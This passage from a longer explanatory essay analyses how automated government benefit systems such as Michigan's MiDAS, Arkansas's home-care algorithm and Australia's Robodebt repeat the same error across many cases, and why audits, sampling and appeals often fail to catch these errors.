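The department reviewed each case in which it had unlawfully cancelled a payment, and offered compensation only where it concluded that a proper use of the discretion would have saved the payment. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that by 1 December 2025 the department had recommended immediate compensation 651 times, and 604 people had received a total of $872,963.80, about $1,445 each. By the department's own assessment, asking the missing question would have changed the outcome in roughly two thirds of the cases. The true share may be higher, since reviewers also turned people down when the files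 held too little information to show a loss.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman judged this approach neither fair nor reasonable. The department first wrote to the people affected in June 2025, more than three years after the earliest cancellations, without telling them when their payment had stopped. People it turned down had to find old evidence to challenge the result, and anyone who had borrowed money to get through the four weeks had to claim the cost separately. The Ombudsman recommended that the department ask people about all their losses, including stress, before deciding what to pay.

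Better letters would have helped, but this error is harder to undo than the British one. Johnson's paydays are on record, so anyone can recalculate what she should have received. The Australian cancellations depended on a judgement about each person's circumstances in a particular week between 2022 and 2024, and nobody had a reason to record all of those circumstances at the time.

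## Does the same error rate do more harm when the errors are correlated?

The faults in Colorado, Britain and Australia recurred in every case that triggered them. They may still have done no more harm than the same number of scattered mistakes. Whether they did more depends partly on arithmetic and partly on how a wrong decision affects the person who gets it.

### How many errors to expect

Suppose an agency decides N cases, and each decision has a probability p of being wrong. The expected number of errors is Np, however strongly the errors are correlated. With 100,000 cases and an error probability of 2%, the expected number is 2,000.

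Correlation changes how far the actual number is likely to be from 2,000. Let r be the correlation between errors in any two cases. It is 0 if an error in one case makes an error in the other no more likely, and 1 if the two are always right or wrong together. Each case on its own adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the total. It can also be paired with N − 1 others, and each pairing adds r times that amount. Altogether:

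variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is roughly the typical gap between the actual number of errors and the expected number. If r is 0, the standard deviation is about 44, so the agency will almost always make between 1,850 and 2,150 errors. If r is 1, it is 14,000, because there is a 98% chance of no errors and a 2% chance that all 100,000 decisions are wrong.

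Most offices probably fall between these extremes. Suppose caseworkers follow a new manual that is as likely to be wrong as right on some point. They get 0.6% of cases wrong if the manual is correct and 3.4% if it is faulty. The average is still 2%, and r is only 0.01, too small for anyone to notice by comparing a few files. Yet the standard deviation is about 1,400, more than thirty times what it would be with independent errors. The agency will make about 600 errors or about 3,400, and hardly ever a number close to the average of 2,000.

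These probabilities are predictions that could be made before the agency adopts the manual or the program. After that, the fault is either there or not. A government that runs fifty programs, each with its own 2% chance of total failure, should expect one to fail, even though that risk may seem tolerable for a single program.

If every error does the same harm, correlation doesn't change the expected harm, because a 2% chance of 100,000 errors averages out to 2,000 errors. Correlation matters when harm grows faster than the number of errors. Suppose everyone who gets a wrong decision appeals, and the tribunal can hear 2,500 appeals a year. If the errors are independent, it will almost always hear them all. With the doubtful manual, there is an even chance that about 900 people have to wait. With a program that is either entirely right or entirely wrong, the tribunal has no appeals to hear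 in most years, but in a bad year 97,500 people have to wait. An agency could hire more staff that year, but some of those people would probably run out of money first.

### Who bears the errors

Correlation can also concentrate errors on particular people without changing the total. Suppose 100,000 claimants each receive twelve monthly decisions and 2% of the decisions are wrong, or 24,000 a year. If the errors are independent, about 21.5% of claimants get at least one, since the chance of twelve correct decisions in a row is 0.98 to the twelfth power, or about 78.5%. If a coding fault always affects the same 2% of claimants, those 2,000 people get all 24,000 wrong decisions, twelve each.

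| Wrong decisions in the year | Claimants, if errors are independent | Claimants, if a fault always affects the same 2% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78,470 | 98,000 |
| One | 19,220 | 0 |
| Two | 2,160 | 0 |
| Three or more | 150 | 2,000 (all twelve times) |

If each wrong decision costs 300 euros, most people affected by independent errors lose 300 euros in the year, while those affected by the fault lose 3,600. Many households could cover one missed payment from savings or a loan from a relative, but not twelve. If hardship rises with the square of the number of errors a person suffers, the fault does almost ten times as much harm as the independent errors.

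Most of the hardship may instead come from the first error. Someone with no savings may lose a flat after a single missed payment, and the next eleven may add little further harm. If the first error does nearly all the damage, independent errors are much worse than correlated ones, because they reach almost eleven times as many people.

Caseworkers' errors are also correlated from month to month. An official who misread a claimant's file in January may copy the result in February. Some coding faults recur less often than the one in the table; Anna's affects her about once a year. Errors can also be concentrated on the same people across organisations, for example if many employers use the same algorithm and it rejects the same applicants each time.

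### What removing noise achieves

Kahneman described a simple equation to Nesterak that seems to favour software:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Mean squared error is the average of the squared errors, so large errors count for more than small ones. Each error is the bias, which is the average error, plus that decision's deviation from the average. The deviations add up to zero, so mean squared error equals the squared bias plus the average squared deviation. That second term is the square of the noise, which is the standard deviation of the errors.

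Anna's three officials underpaid her by 300, 0 and 175 euros. Their mean squared error is about 40,200, of which about 25,100 comes from bias and about 15,100 from noise. A program that paid everyone in her position the officials' average award, 142 euros, would remove the noise and leave the bias unchanged, so the mean squared error would fall by 38%. Sunstein's argument, in its simplest form, is that removing noise reduces error even if nothing else improves.

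But the average loss would still be 158 euros. Nobody would receive the correct amount, whereas a third of claimants did before if each official handled a third of the files. So the change reduces harm if harm is proportional to squared error, leaves it the same if harm is proportional to the money lost, and increases it if every underpayment is equally harmful, whatever its size.

Software can also increase the bias. The program the ministry bought underpays Anna by 300 euros, which gives a mean squared error of 90,000, more than twice the officials'. Its error would have been lower than theirs only if its bias had been below about 200 euros.

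Sunstein expects algorithms to reduce bias as well. *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023) describes an algorithm that Kleinberg and colleagues compared with American bail judges. The strictest judges could have achieved the same reduction in crime while jailing only 48.2% as many people. Sunstein attributes this to the algorithm being less biased than the judges as well as free of noise. The judges did badly with the riskiest defendants, apparently because they gave too much weight to the current charge.

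That algorithm predicted behaviour, which researchers could observe at least for the defendants judges released. An encoded rule is an interpretation of a law, and nothing Anna does after payday will show which month her wages belonged to. So it is harder to tell whether a program like hers has reduced the bias or increased it.

*The Misuse of Algorithms in Society* (2023) also argues that algorithms may not always eliminate noise, because the data may contain measurement errors and because nondeterministic systems can give different answers to the same question.

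Even when software removes noise without changing bias, the equation doesn't account for who suffers the errors or when. In the example of the twelve monthly decisions, both systems make 24,000 errors of 300 euros, so they have the same mean squared error. The equation is enough to compare their harm only if the harm from each decision is proportional to its squared error and doesn't depend on any other decision. It isn't enough when the same household loses money month after month, or when thousands of people need help at once. According to The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023), Sunstein recommends cost-benefit tests for government algorithms, and such tests could include these effects.

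### Michigan's fraud rule

In Michigan, an automated system led to tens of thousands of false findings of fraud within two years. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency was short of money after the 2008 financial crisis. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and that the state's auditor found it may have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. The agency bought the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, and used it to decide fraud cases from October 2013 until August 2015. *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2020) gives the fullest account of the rules and quotes a contractor who recommended automation to reverse a culture in which staff were reluctant to find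 fraud because they considered it "too punitive".

Fraud under Michigan law required an overpayment that the claimant had caused by an intentional and material falsehood or omission. MiDAS used a crude substitute for each of these requirements.

MiDAS looked for overpayments by comparing benefits with wages. People claimed benefits for particular weeks, but employers reported wages by the quarter. If an employer did not supply weekly figures, MiDAS divided the quarter's wages equally among its thirteen weeks. Anyone who had worked for part of a quarter and claimed benefits for the rest then appeared to have earned money while claiming. Kevin Grifka, an electrician, earned $9,407.13 before he was laid off in February 2014 and nothing for the rest of the quarter. Spread over thirteen weeks, his wages came to about $724 a week, including the weeks when he had no job.

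To establish intent, MiDAS sent claimants a questionnaire about whether they had deliberately given false information and why they had felt entitled to benefits. If a claimant did not reply within ten days online or fourteen by post, the system recorded deliberate fraud. It did the same if the claimant ticked "I needed the money", or an answer indicating that someone else had filed or certified the claim, even if the claimant had denied lying. The agency checked claims going back six years and often posted the questionnaire to an online account that the claimant had stopped using.

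### How many findings were wrong

Fraud cases rose from 7,164 in 2013 to 23,385 in 2014, according to Bridge Magazine. After lawsuits and federal criticism, the agency reviewed its findings.

The most often quoted error rate for MiDAS, 93%, comes from an early review of cases that the computer had decided alone. Michigan's unemployment agency overturned 20,965 of the 22,427 fraud findings in that review (Associated Press, 2017). *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports the results of the final review, which covered 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. Reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had decided and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator, for a total of about 44,000 reversals, or 70%.

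Including 4,955 cases resolved on appeal, there were 67,739 findings against 49,910 people. The federal court wrote of 67,740 individuals, but that is almost certainly the number of cases. Carr and others say the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people, but that figure probably comes from an early estimate of everyone accused, rightly or wrongly. If the reversals were spread evenly, the number wrongly accused would be nearer 35,000.

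A reversal did not always mean that the person had been entitled to the money. The agency said that in most reversed cases, the person had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. Reviewers also overturned every finding that rested only on an unanswered questionnaire, so some real fraud may have gone unpunished.

Cases that went to an investigator were reversed about half as often, although they may have been different kinds of cases. But the investigators' errors were correlated too. Staff who decided cases themselves could use the same decision trees as the computer. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement. For 72% of them, the reason was that the agency had averaged wages over the quarter.

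### What a finding cost

The penalty was four times the overpayment, or twice the amount for a first overpayment under $500, plus interest of 1% a month. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* gives the example of a claimant who had received $10,000 and would be billed $50,000 before interest. Michigan's penalty and interest fund grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year. The state later cut the penalty to 100% of the overpayment.

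If people did not pay, the agency took their tax refunds and then part of their wages. Nancy DeRocco's alleged overpayment of about $3,000 grew to more than $14,000. The agency took over $2,000 from her tax refunds and then a quarter of each paycheck. She asked for a hardship waiver, but the agency refused on the grounds that the debt was due to fraud. In October 2015 she filed for bankruptcy. "I was barely making it," she told Bridge Magazine. ABI's *Jobless Errors Forced Hundreds of Bankruptcies* cites a Detroit Free Press report that false findings may have forced hundreds of people into bankruptcy. Carr adds that some lost their homes and that others still fail credit checks.

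DeRocco's case shows why hardship can rise faster than the money lost. She might have managed without her tax refund, but not after losing a quarter of her pay as well. The fraud finding also disqualified her from the waiver that might have limited the damage.

Correlation did not cause all of this harm. If officials had made 44,000 unrelated mistakes under the same law, each victim would still have faced the fourfold penalty. Michigan's error rate was also so high that unrelated errors at the same rate would have been a disaster.

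Correlation probably increased the harm by concentrating the errors on the same people. One claimant, Hyon Pak, received four fraud findings on a single day in December 2014, and the agency later reversed all of them. Construction workers, who are often laid off every winter, could receive both wages and benefits in the same quarter year after year.

The errors also arrived faster than the agency could deal with them. Jason Doss, a car worker, learned that he supposedly owed $84,000 when the agency began taking a quarter of his pay. The debt apparently concerned benefits he had already defended successfully before a judge. He had to call five or ten times to get through, then waited 45 minutes and was transferred three times, and staff just repeated the amount. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog peaked at more than 26,000 appeals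 in April 2015. But the backlog may have included ordinary benefit disputes, and the agency had laid off 400 employees, a third of its workforce, in 2012. So some people would have had to wait even if the errors had been scattered.

### The lawsuits

A first group of claimants sued state officials in April 2015, and the agency switched off automatic fraud decisions that August. A settlement in February 2017 required the agency to review the old findings and ended the practice of spreading wages over the quarter. The final review led to refunds of about $20.8 million.

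Refunds did not cover the consequences of losing the money. The agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman and took his tax refund in June 2015, while his protest was still unresolved. He sued for damages in September, and three weeks later the agency declared its findings void. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that people could claim damages from the state for violations of their constitutional right to due process, which includes notice and a chance to be heard. Two of the dissenting judges thought that only the legislature could create such a remedy. The third would have kept an older test and refused damages in this case.

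The state agreed to pay $20 million that October. Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that a judge gave final approval in January 2024 and that about 3,200 people would share the money. That averages about $6,250 each before legal fees, with people who had suffered a traumatic event, such as losing a home, receiving more.

The claimants in *Cahoo* were less successful. In 2020 the federal court refused to let them sue on behalf of everyone whose case had gone through MiDAS. It found strong evidence that the procedures were unfair, but the cases differed. Some people never received a notice, others received a confusing one, and only some had their wages spread over the quarter. Four claimants settled with the software contractors for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. The agency's supervisors won their part of the case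 in the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), because the claimants had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law.

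## Why can a repeated error go unnoticed inside the agency?

Agencies are often slow to notice an error that a program keeps repeating, partly because staff tend to discover mistakes when two caseworkers decide similar cases differently. A program that always makes the same mistake produces no such differences. Michigan's unemployment agency had all of its false fraud findings on file, yet it stopped the automatic decisions only after claimants had sued.

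Suppose two officials decide the same 1,000 claims, each of which can only be granted or refused. Each official gets 5% wrong, or about 50 claims, and their errors are independent. They disagree on about 95 claims and are both wrong on two or three, so comparing their decisions exposes nearly all the errors, though someone still has to work out who is right. Now suppose that all their errors come from the same faulty manual. They make the same 50 errors and agree on all 1,000 claims, so a comparison exposes none of the errors, just as it would if a program were run twice on the same claims.

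Offices rarely have two officials decide the same claim on purpose, but it happens by accident when a claimant moves to another district or a colleague takes over a file during someone's holiday. If the second official disagrees with the first, someone has a reason to check the statute. These disagreements draw attention to points that officials interpret differently, such as Norway's four-week travel limit, but not to a misreading they share.

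### How large a sample?

Agencies also look for errors by having reviewers recheck a random sample of decisions. The sample need not be large. If a fault affects 0.5% of cases, a random sample of 500 has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.995^500) of including at least one affected case, and includes two or three on average.

Real samples are often bigger. The *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026) from Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) reports that reviewers checked 3,998 Universal Credit claims for the latest error figures. That is only 0.07% of all claims, but if a fault affected one claim in a thousand, the sample would have a 98% chance of including an example. A sample this size can still miss very rare faults. One that affected 1,000 of the roughly 5.7 million claims would be absent from it about half the time.

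The reviewer also has to recognise the error. If the fault affects 0.5% of cases and the reviewer has probability q of recognising the error in each affected case, a sample of 500 exposes the fault with probability 1 − (1 − 0.005q)^500. This probability is 92% if q is 1 and 22% if q is 0.1, and if q is 0, it is zero for any sample size.

When the reviewer's reference answer comes from the same reading of the law as the program, q is close to 0. Anna's award of zero passes a review based on the same guidance, just as it passes a test based on the specification. With a larger sample, the reviewer would only approve more awards with the same error.

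### Whose answer counts as correct?

The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) gives DWP's estimates of official error for 2025–26 as £1.1 billion in overpayments and £1.2 billion in underpayments. An official error is an incorrect payment caused by "a failure to act, a delay or a mistaken assessment" on the government's side alone, a definition wide enough to include a misreading of the law. The auditor uses the legislation as its standard, but the estimates come from DWP's reviewers, who check the claimant's papers and the department's computer systems to see whether the award fits the circumstances the claimant reported. The reviewers are a separate team from the officials they check, but both probably learned the law from the same guidance.

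Whether reviewers notice an error also depends on which records they check. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) explains that, before the 2021–22 figures, reviewers checked State Pension payments only against information the department already held. When they began contacting pensioners as well, they found new types of error.

Some faults cannot appear in the sample because it includes only claims in payment. Reviewers would never see Anna's file for May, when she received nothing. They would not see refused claims either, so they would miss a fault like Colorado's cancer rule, which denied people Medicaid. DWP estimates that underpayments of its main disability benefit would rise by £8.4 million if refused claims had the same error rate as claims in payment, and by £304.8 million under an extreme assumption about appeals. DWP is probably right that the omission has little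 effect on the national total, but a fault that barely changes the total could still be serious for the people refused. Reviewers also check that a sanction reduced a Universal Credit award by the right amount, but not whether officials followed the correct procedure in deciding on the sanction, so they could miss an omitted step like the one in Australia.

Reviewers must also decide who made an error. Since 2018–19 the National Audit Office has objected that DWP blames claimants for some misdeclared income from other benefits, although the department's own records show what it pays them. In the latest figures, failures to take such income into account led to £62 million in overpayments. If reviewers record a mistake as the claimant's, nobody has much reason to examine how the department handled the information.

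Carer's Allowance is a recent example of guidance that was wrong for years. It pays £83.30 a week to people who spend at least 35 hours a week caring for a disabled person and earn no more than £196. Anyone who earns a penny more loses the whole week's allowance, so whether carers with irregular hours qualify can depend on how officials average their earnings. *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (Sayce, 2025) found that operational guidance from 2020 was inconsistent with the regulations. The Department for Work and Pensions has accepted that its averaging guidance was incorrect. Public Sector Executive dates the problem from April 2015 to September 2025 and reports that the department will review more than 200,000 cases.

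DWP's reviewers last measured errors in Carer's Allowance between March and September 2024, while the faulty guidance was in force. They attributed overpayments worth 0.5% of spending to official error, 1.0% to claimants' mistakes and 2.5% to fraud. If they relied on the guidance, they would have approved decisions that followed it and may have blamed some carers for the department's mistake. They could have noticed the conflict if they relied on the regulations instead, but the department corrected the guidance only after the outside review. Sayce credits carers who spoke out, met and realised that they were not alone. These carers had compared cases, which the department had not done. As in Norway, officials rather than software applied the faulty guidance.

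In American food aid, the people who check decisions are more separate from the people who make them, because states decide the claims and the federal government publishes their error rates. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) puts the national rate for the 2025 fiscal year at 10.62%, or $10.1 billion in overpayments and underpayments. It says the rate measures how accurately states determine who is eligible and for how much. A state that misreads federal rules can therefore fail the check even if all its staff agree. But the Food and Nutrition Act excludes from the rate any errors that a state made by following written federal policy. If the department misread the law in writing and every state followed it, the rate would not rise.

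States with error rates of 6% or more must pay between 5% and 15% of the cost of benefits, in most cases starting as early as October 2027. This gives them a strong reason to reduce the errors that reviewers count, but no reason to question the federal interpretation of the rules.

### Arkansas's home-care algorithm

Arkansas pays for home care for disabled people who might otherwise live in a nursing home. Until 2016, nurses interviewed each person, filled in a 286-question survey and set the weekly hours of care, up to 56. The state then replaced the nurses' judgement with an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says the federal Medicaid agency had approved its new care programme on the understanding that it would use an objective tool. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2020) reports that officials also expected a computer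 to be cheaper and impartial.

The algorithm sorted people into 23 categories, which determined their hours of care. interRAI, a non-profit coalition, designed the algorithm, and a software vendor translated its 17 pages of code into the system Arkansas used. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the legal-aid lawyer who fought the change, reports that about 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the programme faced cuts. The system recorded an amputee as having "no foot problems", and gave someone with quadriplegia, dementia and schizophrenia the same hours as someone with quadriplegia alone.

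Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid of Arkansas sued in 2016. In court, he asked the algorithm's author, Brant Fries, to check by hand the case of Ethel Jacobs, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. Fries found that the system had made "a mistake", and the state's lawyer admitted it. Colin Lecher later described two coding faults in a Verge article that Calo and Citron cite. The vendor had used a version of the algorithm that left out diabetes problems. Cerebral palsy was also coded wrongly, which changed the hours of hundreds of people, mostly by reducing them.

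Comparing the vendor's software with the correct version of the algorithm could have revealed that the software left out diabetes problems, but not that the algorithm itself was flawed, for example in ignoring dementia in someone with quadriplegia. Someone had to compare the assigned hours with what the person needed to notice that kind of flaw.

The agency's officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked, and the agency and its partners conceded that they often lacked the expertise to detect its errors. They could still compare the algorithm's awards with the nurses' earlier ones, since many people on the programme had received both. But the agency had bought the algorithm partly to correct the nurses, so a large difference may have looked like evidence that it was working. De Liban's clients knew that their disabilities had not improved, even though their care had fallen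 by 43% on average.

De Liban compared the code and the assessors' handbook with the cases of more than 150 people who had asked for help. People with absurd results were more likely to call a lawyer, so these cases were better than a random sample for finding errors, but errors in people's favour would probably go unreported. The work took hundreds of hours. Fries acknowledged that other mistakes probably remained but offered no systematic way to find them.

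A federal judge barred the agency from automating these decisions until it could explain them. In May 2018 a state judge barred the algorithm because the public had not received proper notice of it. Both rulings concerned procedure rather than accuracy. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports that a federal official then told the state it could not let nurses use their discretion instead.

### What a fixed program makes easier

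De Liban could learn the algorithm's rules from 150 cases because the algorithm applied the same rules to everyone. The same number of decisions made by nurses might have revealed only those nurses' individual habits. Anyone with access to a program can also change one fact at a time and see how the award changes, as often as they like. An official who gets the same file twice may remember the first answer, or give a different one for reasons unrelated to the file.

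A program's repeated error is harder to notice by accident than an official's, but easier to trace once someone suspects it, because the fault shows which other cases to check. If somebody realises that Anna's award is wrong because two wages fell in May, a database search can list everyone else with two paydays in a month. If an official had misread her file, a reviewer would have to reopen the official's other files to find out whether the mistake had happened again.

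This advantage depends on access to the algorithm and on somebody wanting to check it. When lawyers asked Idaho to explain cuts made by its home-care software, the state called the algorithm a trade secret. According to Calo and Citron, a court later found that the agency had known up to 15% of recipients would not get enough money, but never checked how many were affected. Upturn's *Calculated Need* advises advocates on how to obtain and analyse such algorithms when agencies do not examine them.

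### Tests that need no reference answer

Testers can check a program without knowing the right answer to any case. In metamorphic testing, the tester changes an input in a way that should change the output predictably or not at all, then runs the program again. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of an angle still knows that adding a full turn should not change the sine.

In *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022) applied metamorphic testing to OpenTaxSolver, a free program for American tax returns. They worked with tax experts to derive 16 relations from the tax authority's publications. One concerns the earned income tax credit, which supports workers on low and moderate incomes. For 2020, married couples who filed together could not receive it if their income was above $56,844.

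A tester can check whether the program applies an income limit without knowing the correct refund. For example, the tester prepares two returns for a couple whose $60,000 income makes them ineligible for a credit. The returns are identical except that one claims no credit and the other claims $2,000. Both should produce the same refund, so if the second refund is $2,000 larger, the program has failed to apply the limit.

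A search tool randomly generated thousands of such pairs for each relation. The table shows the average number that failed across ten 15-minute runs.

| What should make no difference | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming the credit as a couple above the income limit | 0 of 37,035 | 0 of 37,170 | 18,258 of 18,258 | 16,556 of 16,556 |
| Claiming the credit as a spouse filing separately | 0 of 37,634 | 0 of 36,660 | 16,381 of 19,936 | Law changed |
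| Listing medical expenses below 7.5% of income | 0 of 36,801 | 0 of 36,210 | 15 of 36,160 | 5,508 of 27,348 |

The 2018 and 2019 versions passed every test that applied to them. The 2020 version failed seven of the 16 relations, so updates had probably introduced faults. One fault was a missing check that should have denied the credit to spouses who filed separately. No one repaired it, but from 2021 the law allowed those spouses to receive the credit, so leaving out the check was no longer an error.

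These counts don't measure how many taxpayers got a wrong result. A single missing condition can cause all 18,258 failures, and a couple who knew they were ineligible would not have claimed the credit. Taxpayers who relied on the program could face a penalty, because American tax courts do not accept misuse of tax software as an excuse.

Metamorphic tests also miss errors that affect related cases equally. If a program paid everyone ten euros too little, comparing its awards with one another would not reveal the error. A second program written by a different team might reveal it, unless that team had made the same mistake.

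The relations come from someone's reading of the law, but that reading can be much less detailed than the one in the program. For Anna's supplement, a tester might propose that two people with the same steady yearly wage should receive the same total, however often their employers pay them. Anna's thirteen wages come to 11,700 euros. A colleague who earns that sum in twelve monthly instalments of 975 euros gets the full supplement every month, or 3,600 euros a year. Anna gets 3,300 euros because she receives nothing for May.

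The test would reveal that difference before the program went live, even if no one had settled what "income in the month" means. The ministry could still reply that the statute makes paydays matter, as the British department argued against Danielle Johnson, but it would have to defend that reading while the definition was still easy to change.

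## Why do individual appeals often fail to stop a repeated error?

If nobody catches a wrong rule before a program goes live, the people it harms can still appeal. For an appeal to correct the rule as well as one decision, someone has to suspect that the decision is wrong, appeal it, and win because the rule is unlawful. The agency then has to apply the ruling to everyone else.

Anna's case could fail to correct the program at any of these points. The letter refusing her supplement gives her income for May as 1,800 euros, which matches her bank statement, so she may see nothing wrong. If she does, she may decide that 300 euros isn't worth months of paperwork. If she appeals, the tribunal might award her the money because the office ignored one of her letters, without deciding what "income in the month" means. Even if it decides that point in her favour, the ministry can pay her and leave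 the program as it is.

A single ruling could correct every error that one rule has caused, whereas scattered errors each need their own appeal. A repeated error also gives many people the chance to obtain that ruling. If only one in 1,000 affected people appeals and wins on the law, an error that affects 10,000 people will almost certainly lead to at least one such win. Most people's reluctance to appeal therefore delays correction but rarely prevents it, provided that judges can recognise the error and the agency acts on their rulings. In Australia the agency did not act on them, and judges in the Netherlands took years to recognise the error.

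### How Robodebt created debts

Under the scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government demanded money back from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019. The fullest account is the *Report* (2023) of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that could compel officials and ministers to give evidence. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* condenses its findings.

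Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the scheme relied on the tax office's annual figures. It spread the year's earnings evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. In an invented example, Tom earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, $26,000 in all. He then becomes a student, claims a benefit for the remaining thirteen fortnights and correctly reports no earnings. Averaging makes it look as if he earned $1,000 in every fortnight. If his benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar above $400, he appears to have received $300 too much each time, and the department bills him for $3,900 that he does not owe.

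Peter Whiteford, who studied averaging for the royal commission, notes in Austaxpolicy that it fails for many people who don't work standard full-time hours, and especially for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Michigan's MiDAS made the same mistake with quarterly wages. (Income apportionment, in which Australian staff spread the pay on a single payslip over the fortnights it overlapped, was a separate error.)

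Averaging had a legitimate use. Before Robodebt, officials rarely used it, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the earnings had been regular. Under Robodebt, the average could be the only evidence. People could replace it with their real fortnightly earnings, but the scheme covered payments going back to 2010–11, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission*, and few people keep payslips that long. When the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, tested it on 2,600 recipients in 2015, about 60% did not respond.

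The department had reason to expect wrong debts. Its own analysis in 2014 showed that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff reached by hand. That year, a lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that such debts might not be consistent with it. The proposal sent to a cabinet committee in March 2015 did not explicitly mention averaging and stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

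Staff handled the cases manually from July 2015, and an online system followed in 2016. After public criticism, the minister restored a manual step in early 2017, but the department still used averaging for 52% to 66% of debts in the following three financial years. The royal commission considered removing people from the process a key factor in the harm, but restoring some of them did not remove the error, because they applied the same rule.

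### Hundreds of rulings against averaging

People who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace the department's decision with its own. The tribunal wasn't a court, so its rulings settled only the case in front of it. The Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, a speech about the legislation replacing the tribunal, explains that welfare cases began in a first tier, where hearings were private, only the applicant attended, and decisions were not published. Either side could then ask for a second review, whose outcome would be public.

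On 8 March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who had served on the tribunal for almost 40 years, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment. He told the department to recalculate the debt from fortnightly pay records, which it had the legal power to obtain. He reached the same conclusion in four more cases that year.

Other members agreed with him. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister's account, lists 424 cases in which the tribunal rejected averaging. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* gives 431, and another 114 in which the tribunal accepted it. The commission corrected its report four days after publication, which may explain the difference between the 424 and 431 figures.

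These 545 rulings show how few people reached the tribunal. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the scheme wrongly took more than $750 million from 381,000 people, or about one ruling for every 700 people. Others may have persuaded the department to change a debt before it reached the tribunal. In Michigan, where fraud penalties were heavy, appeals still resolved only about 7% of cases.

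The department never appealed against Carney's decisions, and his claimants had no reason to because they had won, so the cases did not reach the tier that published its rulings. One of the department's lawyers had concluded that the March decision contained no legal error. The department accepted the result for that claimant but kept averaging other people's earnings.

The department justified this by pointing out that not all tribunal members had adopted Carney's reasoning. But it had not told them about the earlier decisions or that it had let them stand, and they could hardly adopt reasoning they had never seen. According to the commission, the 114 rulings in the department's favour did not address the legal provisions that might have made averaging unlawful. NAV in Norway also took mixed rulings as a sign that the law was unclear.

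Another explanation for not appealing was that appeals would have put welfare recipients through a second hearing. The commission was sceptical that this had been the motive. Concern for recipients might justify leaving one ruling alone, but here the legality of a national programme was in doubt. After another adverse ruling in May 2018, a government lawyer noted that an appeal would make the question of legality public and undermine the department's "whole approach". The Department of Social Services dropped its appeal in that case.

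Some officials didn't read the rulings. The manager of the appeals branch told the commission that she had not read Carney's March decision, although she had sent the department's chief lawyer summaries of the relevant cases. She said that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, which works out to about 33 per person.

### The court cases and the repayments

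In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton asked the Federal Court to rule on her debt. The department recalculated it five days after she filed her claim. Government lawyers advised in March that she had good prospects of winning. Deanna Amato brought a second case in June. The commission found that the government tried to avoid a ruling on averaging in both cases.

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, gave an opinion on averaging that meant the scheme could not continue. The head of the agency took about five weeks to tell the minister. In October another lawyer advised that the government had no "properly arguable defence" to Amato's claim. On 19 November the minister announced that the department would no longer raise debts solely by averaging. Later that month the Federal Court declared Amato's debt unlawful, with the government's consent.

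In 2020 the government cancelled about 470,000 debts based wholly or partly on averaging. *Rewinding Robodebt* (Browne and Brumby-Rendell, 2020) gives the refunds as $721 million for 373,000 people, about $1,900 each. Almost 50,000 further debts needed no refund because nobody had paid any of the money. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims, presumably using a broader definition.

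Refunds did not compensate people for the harm the demands had caused. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after receiving debt demands, and was confident that there were other such deaths. A class action settled in 2021 led to payments of about $112 million in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The lawyers appealed the settlement in September 2024, after the commission uncovered new evidence.

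A judge approved a second settlement in June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people will share $475 million, an average of $3,800 each. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* says they should receive the money before the end of 2026. Parliament passed a law in September to protect the payments from tax and benefit deductions.

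The government had expected the scheme to save $4.8 billion. The commission estimated the actual saving at $406 million, against costs of $971 million up to 2021–22. SBS News now puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion.

### When the court makes the same mistake

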